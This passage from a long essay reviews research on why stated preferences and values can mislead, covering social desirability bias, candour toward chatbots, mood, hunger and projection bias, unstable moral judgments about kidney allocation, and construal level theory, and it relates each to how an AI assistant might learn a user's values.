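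Both techniques suit a company that wants to know how many of its users hold some embarrassing preference. Google built a form of randomised response into its Chrome browser in 2014 to collect statistics on settings without learning any individual user's settings. The techniques are much less useful to an assistant trying to learn about one particular user. In the shoplifting example, 300 of the 650 people who said yes had stolen something, so a yes raises the probability that someone has stolen from 30% to only 46%, and making the answer more informative would reduce that person's privacy.

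### Asking what other people would do

Economists have also tried to avoid the bias by asking people to predict what somebody else would pay. Lusk and Norwood (2009), in *An Inferred Valuation Method*, argue that people get some satisfaction from saying they would pay for a good cause. If someone says they would pay $20 for a wetland, $12 might reflect the value they place on the wetland and $8 the satisfaction of giving that answer. Predicting what a stranger would pay doesn't bring that satisfaction, so the prediction should be nearer $12.

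An experiment that Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported in 2000 supports the idea. Before a charity daffodil sale, they asked Cornell University students whether they would buy at least one daffodil. About 83% said they would, and the students expected 56% of their peers to do so. In fact, 43% bought one. The students predicted their peers' behaviour much more accurately than their own, even though they had good reason to know themselves better.

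In Lusk and Norwood's own experiments, inferred values were also lower than hypothetical ones and close to what people really paid, according to *Preference reversals in contingent and inferred valuation methods* (Stachtiaris, Drichoutis and Klonaris, 2011). In *Bridging the gap between laboratory experiments and naturally occurring markets* (2009), Lusk and Norwood compared laboratory bids with purchases in ordinary markets and found that people bid too much in the laboratory for familiar goods with a moral side, and too little for an unfamiliar good without one. A wish to look good, combined with caution about new products, would produce this pattern, whereas a general tendency to exaggerate would not.

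Norwood and Lusk (2011), in *Social Desirability Bias in Real, Hypothetical, and Inferred Valuation Experiments*, compared the three kinds of valuation. People who bid real money may still want to look good if the experimenter is watching, so real payment does not necessarily remove the bias. *Non-use Economic Values for Little-Known Aquatic Species at Risk* reports their suggestion that the wish to look good can make people more likely to pick one of the options offered in a survey. If the options are conservation programmes, this would overstate the value of conservation in general, whether or not it changed the ranking of the programmes. Entem, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Using inferred valuation to quantify survey and social desirability bias in stated preference research*, used a similar comparison to separate the bias from other flaws in surveys, asking people how they would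 vote on a plan for species at risk and how they thought others would vote.

The method is less reliable with everyday food. Stachtiaris and colleagues interviewed 588 supermarket customers about olive oil and apples with an organic or regional label. Half said what they would pay, and half guessed what the average consumer would pay. Among customers who often bought such products and felt they should, the guesses were free of the inflation in people's own figures. Among customers who rarely bought them, the guesses were higher than people's own figures, probably because someone who doesn't care for organic apples knows that other shoppers do. Nobody had to buy anything, so the experiment can't show which figures were right.

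It also shows that the method is limited for learning about an individual, because Ana's guess about the average shopper is evidence about Ana only to the extent that she assumes others are like her.

### Scales that claim to detect the bias

If researchers could measure how strongly each person tends to flatter themselves, they could correct for it. Social desirability scales are designed to measure this tendency. The best known is the Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960, which has 33 true-or-false statements, including "I have never intensely disliked anyone" and "I like to gossip at times". The respondent gets a point for each answer that is admirable but unlikely. Psychologists treat a high score as a warning that the person's other answers are too flattering.

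Some people really are good listeners who rarely gossip, so a high desirability score may reflect an accurate self-description. In 1983 Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with their spouses' descriptions of them. Correcting the self-descriptions with a desirability score should have brought the two closer together. It generally moved them further apart, which suggests that the correction removed real differences between people.

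Later studies also cast doubt on the scales. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, pooled studies in which people filled in such a scale and played games for money where they could be generous or selfish. If high scorers were truly virtuous, they should have been more generous, but scores had little relation to how people played. Lanz and colleagues question whether the scales are valid. In *Do social desirability scales measure dishonesty?* (2021), participants spoke their thoughts aloud while answering, and judges rated how honest each answer was. The judges rated even the socially desirable answers as somewhat honest overall, and participants' scores on the scale were unrelated to how honestly they had described their personality.

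The damage that a bad correction does follows from the earlier equation for stated preferences, $s = v + b_s + e_s$. Suppose that the scale score $m$ picks up some bias and some genuine virtue:

$$m = \alpha b_s + \gamma v + e_m$$

Subtracting $k$ times the score from the statement gives

$$s - km = (1 - k\gamma)v + (1 - k\alpha)b_s + e_s - k e_m$$

The correction helps if α is large and γ is small. In the opposite case, it understates what people value and leaves the exaggeration in place. Suppose Ana and Ben accurately rate the importance of honesty to them at 90 and 85 out of 100. Ana is scrupulous in daily life and scores 25 on the scale, while Ben scores 12. Subtracting half a point for each scale point gives Ana 77.5 and Ben 79, which reverses a correct ranking. If the score measures neither bias nor virtue, subtracting it only adds noise.

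Findings that rely on these scales are therefore open to doubt. Higgins, Longo and Hutchinson (2021), in *Experimental auction confirmation that social desirability bias does not predict willingness to pay*, sold wooden spoons to 92 people, mostly students, in an auction with real money. Bids averaged £1.83 for a spoon with an environmental label and £0.90 for an identical one without. Marlowe–Crowne scores did not predict the bids, but concern for the environment did, at least in part. Higgins and colleagues conclude that buyers act from real concern and not to show off. They also consider whether real money and anonymity left no room for showing off. But if the scale doesn't measure showing off, it would have failed to predict the bids whether or not buyers were doing it. The same doubt applies to the misremembering experiments, which used a short version of this scale as one check against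 self-flattery.

The scales may show that a situation puts people under pressure to look good, even if they can't identify who gave in. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, gave a 13-item version to people applying for jobs at a bank and to professionals who weren't applying for jobs. After the groups were matched on age, education and similar characteristics, the applicants scored about 4.6 points higher. Such a result is useful for deciding where to distrust answers, but not for adjusting each person's answers.

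Value questionnaires are a special case because nearly every value on them is respectable. Shalom Schwartz and colleagues found in 1997 that people who score high on social desirability scales give more weight to values that promote social harmony, such as conformity and benevolence, and less to stimulation and hedonism. They interpreted this mostly as a real difference in values, since people who care about fitting in do hold those values. Schwartz also recommends subtracting each person's average rating from all of their ratings. This corrects for someone who rates every value a point too high, but not for someone who inflates only benevolence.

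### Are people franker with machines?

If people manage impressions only for other people, they should be more candid with a computer. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this with an animated on-screen interviewer that asked health questions. They told some participants that the character was fully automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated reported less fear of disclosure and less impression management. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The character looked the same to everybody, so the difference came from what participants believed. The researchers did not check whether the more candid answers were more accurate.

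Timo Gnambs and Kai Kaspar's 2015 meta-analysis covers experiments in which 125,672 respondents answered questions about sensitive behaviour, such as drug use, on paper or on a computer. People admitted to more on a computer, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive. Both groups filled in the form themselves, so the difference isn't due to removing an interviewer. However, in a 2014 analysis of studies with 16,700 participants, Dimitra Dodou and Joost de Winter found that scores on social desirability scales are practically identical on paper and online. Those scales perform poorly, so the admissions are better evidence of whether people answer so as to look good.

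More admissions do not necessarily mean more truth, as the imaginary organ recipients showed. In a 2008 study, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau asked university graduates about things like poor grades and checked their answers against the university's records. Graduates who answered on the web were more accurate than those who spoke to a human interviewer by telephone, and those who answered a recorded voice came in between. So people do tell machines more of the truth about embarrassing facts. It is less certain how far this applies to values, because people who sincerely hold a flattering view of themselves should give a machine the same answer they would give a person.

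Those machines only recorded answers. Interviewers built on language models also reply, and there is less evidence about them. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, cite an experiment in which a more conversational chatbot got people to disclose more personal information but also slightly increased social desirability bias. Small talk from a chatbot may bring back some of the sense of talking to someone, which a blank form had removed. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, point out that an earlier comparison of human and AI interviewers couldn't settle the matter because student monitors were watching the participants. In their own experiment with 1,800 people, chatbots sometimes summarised an answer and asked whether they had understood it correctly. People tended to agree, even with some wrong summaries, so a user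 who says yes to "So price matters most to you?" may only be being polite.

Much of the supposed evidence that people are candid shows only that they felt comfortable. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) had an AI system call members of an American survey panel, and a human interviewer later asked how the call had gone. Most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a person. But in the second round, 29 of the 70 people who answered the phone hung up during the introduction, and only 24 people completed the follow-up survey. In *MimiTalk*, Liu and Yu (2025) report that AI interviews drew more candid views on sensitive topics such as academic integrity. They base this on an analysis of interviews by ten researchers and had no independent record of what was true.

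People who report similar comfort with disclosing information can still differ in how much they hide. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, a topic that many would rather keep quiet about. Some participants could then edit the transcript before the researchers saw it, and some of these also had an AI tool that highlighted identifying details. All groups reported similar control over their privacy and similar confidence in disclosing information, but those with the tool removed more identifying details.

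Even candid answers have limited value if they contain little information. Dukanovic and Krpan had 159 people complete a personality questionnaire and an interview with a chatbot, which inferred their traits from open answers. On the questionnaire, the 45 job applicants described themselves as more conscientious and outgoing than comparable people who weren't applying. The chatbot's scores were less susceptible to this bias, but they predicted neither education nor job level, whereas conscientiousness on the questionnaire did predict education. The two sets of scores for neuroticism were practically unrelated.

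Both results may be due to noise in the chatbot's scores. Random scores would show no social desirability bias and would predict nothing, and the noisier the chatbot's scores were, the less the pressure to look good could have affected them. The comparison also had only 33 matched pairs, and all the applicants came from one bank. The applicants may have seen less reason to impress the chatbot because the researchers had told them that the personality tests would be used in reports for the employer.

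As with the hotel prices, if everyone exaggerates by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, so a biased measure can predict better than an unbiased but noisy one. *Improving AI Hiring* describes a hiring algorithm that relied most on applicants' own reports of their patience, aversion to risk and confidence in their test answers. Applicants slanted some answers once the algorithm helped decide who got the job, but it still predicted which new employees would qualify for a bonus.

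### When the assistant judges, remembers or acts

The experiments that found people more candid mostly used machines that did nothing with the answers afterwards. A personal assistant differs from those machines in some ways that make people more candid and others that make them less so.

People who expect a machine to judge them still try to look good, but by the standards they think it uses. Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, found that candidates who expect an AI to assess them stress their analytical side and play down empathy, creativity and intuition. An assistant that praises a user's choices or comments on their spending could unintentionally have a similar effect. If users then played down their kindness, a correction that assumes people always exaggerate it would adjust in the wrong direction.

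An assistant's memory can affect how people describe their values in at least two ways. An answer that the assistant keeps is no longer anonymous, and the user may try to look good in case an employer or a spouse reads it one day. But if the assistant already holds a year of the user's bookings, there is little point in falsely claiming to be thrifty. Psychologists have studied a similar situation since 1971 with the *bogus pipeline*, in which they attach people to a machine and convince them that it can detect their true attitudes. Neal Roese and David Jamieson combined 31 such studies in 1993 and found that people's answers became less flattering by d = 0.41. Unlike that machine, an assistant with access to the records can really check what people say. This would mainly discourage deliberate pretence, although looking at the bookings might also correct a sincere mistake.

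People may answer more accurately when an assistant will act on what they say, but this depends on what they stand to gain or lose. A traveller can tell an anonymous survey that they would happily take the train instead of flying to save carbon, and nothing follows from it. If they tell an assistant, they may spend eleven hours on a train, so they have good reason to be accurate, just as the bidders in the spoon auction had reason not to name a price they didn't want to pay. A job applicant has the opposite incentive, because they are rewarded for the impression they make. People may also consider more than their own convenience, since they act more fairly when they know that they are training an AI that others will meet. And an interviewer that talks back can change the opinion it asks about, so even a candid answer may differ from the one the person would have given the day before.

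## Does the mood or the day change the answer?

Mood seems to affect people's answers much less than psychologists once believed. Hunger and similar states have a clearer effect, and they influence choices as well as answers. When people answer the same moral question several times within two weeks, they go against their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. An AI assistant that asks a user once what they value and relies on the answer for months can't tell whether it asked on a typical day.

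### Treating a feeling as an answer

Saying how satisfied you are with your life takes some effort, because you have to review your work, health, family and much else. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suspected that people often skip this review. Instead, they notice whether they feel good or bad at the moment and treat that feeling as their answer. If the feeling comes from something irrelevant, the answer will be inaccurate.

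Other psychologists thought that mood worked through memory, with a sad mood bringing sad events to mind. The two theories make different predictions about people who learn that their sadness has an irrelevant cause. On the memory theory, they should still judge their lives harshly, because the sad memories remain. If they were relying on the feeling itself, they should now disregard it.

In 1983, Schwarz and Clore published two experiments on mood and reported life satisfaction, whose background they described in *Mood as Information* (2003). In the first, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room. The experimenters told some that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. The students then described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail and rated their satisfaction with life. Describing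 a sad event lowered satisfaction, but less so among students who could blame the room for how they felt. Among students who described a happy event, what they had been told about the room made no such difference.

In the second experiment, an interviewer phoned students at the University of Illinois, either on the first sunny days of spring or during a spell of rain, and pretended to be calling from out of town. When the interviewer didn't mention the weather, students were less satisfied with their lives on rainy days. When the interviewer first asked about the weather, as an aside, the difference disappeared. Students who had just been reminded of the rain presumably realised why they felt low and stopped letting it affect how they judged their lives.

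### Larger samples

The difference between sunny and rainy days was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. In *Rain & Happiness* (2015), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn calls this enormous, because people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ by only about 1.5 points. The standard deviation was about 1.69, so the effect size (Cohen's d) was roughly 1.0. With about fourteen students in each group, the margin of error was about 1.3 points either way.

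In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered. Most weather conditions had no relation to satisfaction, and the few significant effects were tiny. The effects were no larger when the weather was unseasonable or differed from the days before.

Other large studies do report an effect. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, found "robust evidence" that daily weather influences life satisfaction in Australia, while Simonsohn describes the effect in the same data as basically zero. Both descriptions can be right. The data contain 90,000 observations with a standard deviation of about 1.52. If half came from sunny days and half from rainy ones, the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant is about

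$$1.96 \times 1.52 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{45{,}000} + \frac{1}{45{,}000}} \approx 0.02$$

points, or about 1% of the original effect. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, also found a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys, and it was stronger among women and people in poor health. Weather may well have some influence, but no one designing a questionnaire needs to worry about it.

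Norbert Schwarz objected to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about people misreading their mood, and that the larger studies didn't measure mood. The objection is reasonable. *The effects of weather on daily mood* (2008) matched the online diaries of 1,233 people with weather station records and found that weather had only a small average effect on mood, so a study can find that rain doesn't change life satisfaction even if mood does. But this small effect also makes the original result harder to believe, since the slight change in mood caused by rain would have had to change satisfaction by a full standard deviation.

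Experiments that induce a mood directly are a better test. Stevie Yap, Lucas and colleagues reported nine of them in 2017, using methods from the earlier research and samples of over a hundred people. Each experiment would almost certainly have detected an effect of d = 1.0. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the effects overall were small. Mood may still affect these answers a little, perhaps by d = 0.1 or 0.2, but probably far less than the famous weather study reported.

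Mood is also hard to correct for because it doesn't always push answers in the same direction. The review *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people answered questions in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing, presumably because their own rooms looked worse by comparison.

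Answers about life satisfaction vary from one occasion to the next. Alan Krueger and David Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, and reported in 2008 that the correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59. If nobody's satisfaction changed in the meantime, about 41% of the variation in a single round of answers was noise. Mood can't account for much of that. Suppose that half the respondents are in a good mood and half in a bad one, and that the two groups' average answers differ by 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2). Each group's average is then 0.1 standard deviations from the overall average, and mood explains 0.1² = 1% of the variation.

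### Values and prices

Nearly all of this research is about satisfaction, whereas value learning is more concerned with values. Experiments that put people in a good or bad mood and then give them a standard value questionnaire seem to be very rare. The theory gives little reason to expect a large effect. Someone in a good mood might conclude that their life is going well, but the mood gives them no reason to rate security above achievement. If it raised all their ratings equally, Shalom Schwartz's method of subtracting each person's average would remove the effect. A more specific emotion could distort the results more. For example, someone whose home has just been burgled might rate security higher for a while.

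What people say matters to them changes over the day if they are asked about the present moment. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior*, participants received prompts on their phones seven times a day for a week. Each prompt asked what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. Someone can care about achievement at ten in the morning and about pleasure at nine in the evening without changing their values. So if an assistant asks "what matters to you here?" in the middle of a task, the answer may apply only to that task.

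There is more evidence on how mood affects what people say they would pay. Xu, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Emotions on Stated Preferences for Environmental Change*, showed 298 people in New Zealand about six minutes of film clips. A happy group saw a marriage proposal and reunions at an airport, a sad group saw a child's hero die, and a neutral group saw a man explain how to grip a golf club. Everyone then made 12 hypothetical choices between beaches that differed in water quality, water clarity, fish populations and distance from home. The films had no significant effect on how much weight people gave to any of these. The emotions that software read from people's faces while they were choosing had no significant effect either. This repeated an earlier null result by Hanley, Boyce and colleagues (2017), in *Sad or Happy?*

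The experiment was a better test of happiness than of sadness. People who saw the sad films said they felt sadder, but the software detected no difference in their faces. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments that did find effects. In one, film clips that induced disgust and sadness changed people's choices. In another, a reassuring picture made people willing to pay more for wolf conservation than a worrying one did. The wolf experiment may not have tested incidental mood, since how frightening people find wolves is a fair reason to pay more or less to have them around.

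### Hunger and other hot states

An incidental mood misleads people about the thing they are judging, whereas hunger, thirst, pain and sexual arousal change what people want, at least for a time. Anger differs from a mood because, as Schwarz and Clore point out, people are "in" a bad mood but angry "about" something. Because they know the cause, they are less likely to mistake their anger for a response to something else, though they may do so once it has faded into a general irritation.

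A hungry person who says they want crisps is telling the truth, but they may misjudge what they will want later. The economist George Loewenstein calls this problem a *hot-cold empathy gap*. People in a "cold" state, such as having just eaten, underestimate how much a "hot" state like hunger will change what they want, and people in a hot state have the same trouble imagining a cold one. In one of his experiments, people could have either a chocolate bar or the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, because they didn't foresee how curious they would become.

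Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested both directions of the gap with 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack to be delivered in a week's time, either fruit or something like a Mars bar or crisps. Some people chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The snack was also due at one of these two times. The percentages who chose an unhealthy snack were:

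| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose when hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose when full | 56% | 26% |

Both rows fall from left to right, so people did take their future hunger into account. But their hunger at the time of choosing also made a difference of 16 to 22 percentage points, even though it would be irrelevant a week later.

### Projection bias

In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin turned this pattern into a formula. Let $u(c, s)$ be how much a person enjoys consuming $c$ in state $s$. Someone who is now in state $s'$ and tries to predict their enjoyment in a future state $s$ arrives at

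$$\tilde{u}(c, s \mid s') = (1 - \alpha)\,u(c, s) + \alpha\,u(c, s')$$

At α = 0 the prediction is correct, and at α = 1 the person expects their tastes not to change. For values in between, they know which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, which is called *projection bias*.

Suppose that a bag of crisps is worth 8 to someone who is hungry and 2 to the same person when full, while an apple is worth 5 either way. The person is hungry now and is ordering a snack for a time when they will be full. At α = 0.4, they expect the crisps to be worth

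$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$$

and order the apple, which is the right decision. At α = 0.6 they expect 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6, so they order crisps that they won't much want.

The Amsterdam results give a rough estimate of α if we treat the percentages as utilities and assume that people whose hunger was the same at both times chose correctly. Of those people, 26% of the full and 78% of the hungry chose the unhealthy snack, a gap of 52 points. Among people who were hungry but would be full later, 42% chose it, which is 16 points above 26% and gives α = 16/52 ≈ 0.31. Among people who were full but would be hungry later, 56% chose it, which is 22 points below 78% and gives α = 22/52 ≈ 0.42.

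An experiment with coffee mugs gives similar values. On average, people who owned a mug wanted $6.37 for it, while people without one would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask $4.39, although both could earn money by guessing accurately. The guesses were off by 46% and 44% of the gap between the two actual averages. The participants were predicting what others would do, so the figures suggest that imagining oneself in another state is about as hard as imagining another person.

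Projection bias also applies to lasting changes. Healthy people predicted that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, but dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Loewenstein and colleagues attributed much of this difference to people underestimating how well they would adapt. Someone who tells an AI system today what medical care they would want when seriously ill may make the same mistake.

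In the second part of the Amsterdam experiment, people could change their minds when the snacks arrived a week later, and they took far more unhealthy snacks than they had ordered. Hunger can't be the whole explanation, because even people who were just as hungry or full as when they first chose did this. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. The result also complicates the estimates of α, which assume that people ordered correctly if they were as hungry then as they would be at delivery. If the choices on delivery are the correct ones, even these people ordered too much fruit.

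The best-known experiment on sexual arousal is *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), by Dan Ariely and Loewenstein. They had 35 male students answer questions about sex, either in a neutral state or while aroused. When asked whether they would tell a woman that they loved her to increase the chance of sex, students in the neutral state averaged 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and aroused students averaged 51. Differences this large in a sample this small are likely to be exaggerated. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the experiment with 91 men and women, found a smaller effect. Both experiments used hypothetical questions, so they show only that arousal changes what people say they would do.

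### Winter boots and convertibles

Projection bias also affects what people buy with their own money. In 2007 Michael Conlin, O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items such as gloves and winter boots. They found that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, customers were about 4% more likely to return the item. A typical customer had apparently overestimated how much they would want it once the weather improved. If the cold had instead reminded people of a real need, they should have returned fewer items.

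Meghan Busse and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in more than 40 million car sales. People bought more convertibles when the weather was warm and sunny and more four-wheel-drive vehicles when it snowed, though they would own the car through every season. The researchers concluded that none of several rational explanations fully accounts for the pattern. The cause could be projection bias, or good weather could draw buyers' attention to the convertible's folding roof.

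These results are a reason not to treat purchases as a more reliable record of preferences than words. A system that learned only from the orders would overestimate how much the customers valued winter boots. Counting the returns too would reduce the error.

Projection bias can also turn random variation in people's states into a steady bias. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that someone with only one chance to buy something is as likely to buy it mistakenly because they want it unusually much that day as to pass it up mistakenly because they want it unusually little. But most people get many chances to buy and few to undo a purchase. They can pass up the convertible on fifty dull days and still buy it on the one sunny day. In the earlier equations, these fluctuations would average out of $e_a$ if every day counted equally, but a permanent decision reflects only the extreme day, so they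 become part of $b_a$. An assistant that carries out every request immediately would make this worse, particularly with nonrefundable bookings.

People may also misjudge an experience afterwards. *Projection Bias in Effort Choices* (2021) notes that they can overlook how much their state at the time affected their enjoyment and credit or blame the product instead. A traveller who arrives exhausted after a delayed flight may give the hotel two stars and tell the assistant never to book it again.

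### The same moral question, several times over

Snacks and boots are minor matters, and one might hope that people are more consistent about life and death. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested this by asking members of the public who should get a kidney. Each question described two hypothetical patients, and participants chose which of them should have priority when only one kidney was available. The descriptions covered eight features:

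- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- chance of rejecting the organ
- hours of work per week after the transplant
- obesity
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes

Participants answered 60 such questions in each session, with up to three days between sessions. Six questions came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed all the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. They were probably more conscientious than the rest, so an ordinary group of annotators might be less consistent.

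Someone who saw a question ten times and chose Patient A eight times went against their usual answer 20% of the time. On average, participants did this between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. A person tossing a coin would do it about 34% of the time over six showings and 38% over ten, rather than 50%, because whichever answer a person gives more often counts as their usual one. On the least stable questions, participants went against their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by tossing a coin.

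Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They were less consistent when the features were evenly divided, when they took many features into account, or when they took longer to answer. Carelessness can't be the main explanation, because careless clicking would produce quick answers and similar error rates on easy and hard questions. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had already found unstable answers about kidneys in a group of fewer than 50 people.

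Keswani and colleagues then checked whether people's overall way of deciding had changed. For each person and session, they fitted a model that predicts the choice from the eight features. They ran the models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and measured how often the predictions matched, after allowing for chance:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected by chance}}{1 - \text{expected by chance}}$$

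If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. This weak trend is better evidence of change than the disagreement itself, because two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. Noise alone would not make them differ more after ten days than after two.

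The changes made people harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, which gave a group of 147 with stable answers and stable models and a group of 153 with unstable answers and unstable models. Models trained on a single participant's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. For a single language model trained on everybody's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors overall. Some of the error is unavoidable. If someone contradicts themselves 20% of the time on a question, no model that always gives the same answer to it can be right more than 80% of the time. But in the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with the time since training. This trend was significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of significance for the second.

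The experiment didn't manipulate mood, so these results don't show that mood was responsible. Fatigue, attention, the time of day and second thoughts could all have played a part. Comparing repeats within a session with repeats across sessions could help narrow down the cause. A mood that lasts all day should affect both showings of a question in the same session, so people would contradict themselves mainly between sessions. Momentary lapses would cause as many contradictions within a session as between sessions. The main stability score combines the two kinds of repeats, so it can't separate these explanations.

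### Noise or a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow some changes in people's answers and ignore others. It should ignore a reversal caused by tiredness, but adopt a participant's new view if they have thought about the patients and concluded that past crimes shouldn't count.

Their stability score doesn't distinguish noise from a change of mind. Suppose two people each see a question ten times over five sessions, and each chooses Patient A eight times and Patient B twice. One chooses B once in the first session and once in the fourth, while the other chooses B both times in the last session. Both score 0.8, but the scattered answers look like noise, and the late switch might be a change of mind. Averaging over several occasions would be right for the first person, but for the second it would preserve an opinion they may have given up.

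Even a clear trend is ambiguous. In the group with stable answers and models, people relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them and less on the others. They may have tired of weighing eight features and taken a shortcut, in which case the early answers are closer to their considered preferences. Or they may have worked out what they believed by answering hundreds of questions, as Slovic's account of constructed preferences would suggest, in which case the later answers are closer. Both explanations fit the same choices, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that a system can't tell which is right without learning people's reasons.

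## Do people answer in the abstract and act in the concrete?

Many psychologists have thought that people answer questions about their values by thinking about life in general, but make choices by thinking about the details in front of them. But in the largest test of this idea, imagining something as distant barely changed how abstractly people thought about it. People do choose differently for later than for now, though much of that difference probably comes from *present bias*, the extra weight people give to immediate outcomes. This bias can arise whether people are thinking abstractly or concretely.

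### Construal level theory

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed *construal level theory* to explain why people respond differently to an event as it gets closer. The theory claims that people think more abstractly about things at a greater *psychological distance*, meaning things that are far off in time or space, that involve people unlike themselves, or that probably won't happen. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The theory also claims that when people think abstractly, they give more weight to their values and less to practicalities.

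If both claims are true, even a sincere answer can mislead. The question "How important is helping others to you?" has no date or place attached, and the answer has no consequences, so a person is likely to answer it abstractly. A request to help somebody this Saturday is near and real, so practical concerns are likely to matter more. The answer to the general question would then overstate how much the value influences the person's choices.

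Suppose Ben judges each option by how well it fits his values, $V$, and how easy it is, $F$, both on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$\text{score} = wV + (1 - w)F$$

In January an assistant asks Ben whether he would like to help at a food bank at eight o'clock on Saturday mornings in June. Helping has $V = 9$ and $F = 2$, while staying in bed has $V = 3$ and $F = 9$. June is distant, so $w$ is 0.7. Helping scores 6.9 and staying in bed scores 4.8, so Ben says yes. When the first Saturday arrives, he thinks as highly of the food bank as before, but $w$ has fallen to 0.4, so staying in bed now scores 6.6 and helping scores 4.8.

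### The supporting experiments

In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year and to choose between two descriptions of each. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, and the difference was large (d = 0.92). In another of their studies, students chose between real academic assignments that varied in difficulty and interest. Interest mattered relatively more when the assignment was far off, and difficulty when it was soon. This second result is impressive because the choice was real, but it has another possible explanation. Students know how busy they are this week but can only guess about later in the term, so they may reasonably worry less about the difficulty of distant work.

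Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009), in *When values matter*, applied the theory to values. In one experiment, people filled in Schwartz's value questionnaire and rated how likely they were to do 30 things, such as using environmentally friendly products, either next week or next year. Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding*, report that the average correlation between people's values and the matching intentions was 0.40 for next year and 0.25 for next week. Values therefore accounted for about 16% of the variation in distant intentions and 6% in near ones.

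Another experiment by Eyal and colleagues resembled Ben's case. They asked people how much time they would give to help a graduate student run experiments, either in a few days or in a few months. Some heard that the sessions were early in the morning, and others that they were in the afternoon. How much people valued benevolence predicted their willingness to help in a few months but not in a few days. The time of day affected their willingness only when the sessions were a few days away.

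People may also be less suggestible when they think abstractly. Ledgerwood and colleagues told participants that they would soon discuss a policy on organ donation with a stranger, whose opinion they were given. Participants moved towards that opinion if the policy would start next week, but not if it would start next year. In a similar experiment on healthcare, participants first did a task that made them think either concretely or abstractly. In the concrete group, the stranger's opinion accounted for 25% of the variation in how participants intended to vote, and their own ideology for 3%. In the abstract group, the figures were 1% and 17%. If this is right, abstract questions have an advantage for value learning, because the answers depend less on the opinions of whoever happens to be around.

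*Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* (2009) found a similar pattern for altruism in five experiments. People said they would be more likely to act altruistically in the distant future than in the near future, and this was mainly true of people with strong moral values.

However, most of these experiments measured opinions and intentions rather than behaviour. Eyal and colleagues compared people's stated values with what they said about next week and next year, but did not observe what anyone did when next week came. People often fail to carry out their intentions, even for the near future. So even if these results are correct, they show that people say different things about different dates, which is only half of the claim that people answer in the abstract and act in the concrete.

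### Does distance make people think abstractly?

In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled 310 estimates from 125 studies of how distance affects abstract thinking. For distance in time, the effect was about d = 0.5. Most of the studies were small, though, and the researchers found some evidence that journals had more readily published studies that found an effect than studies that didn't.

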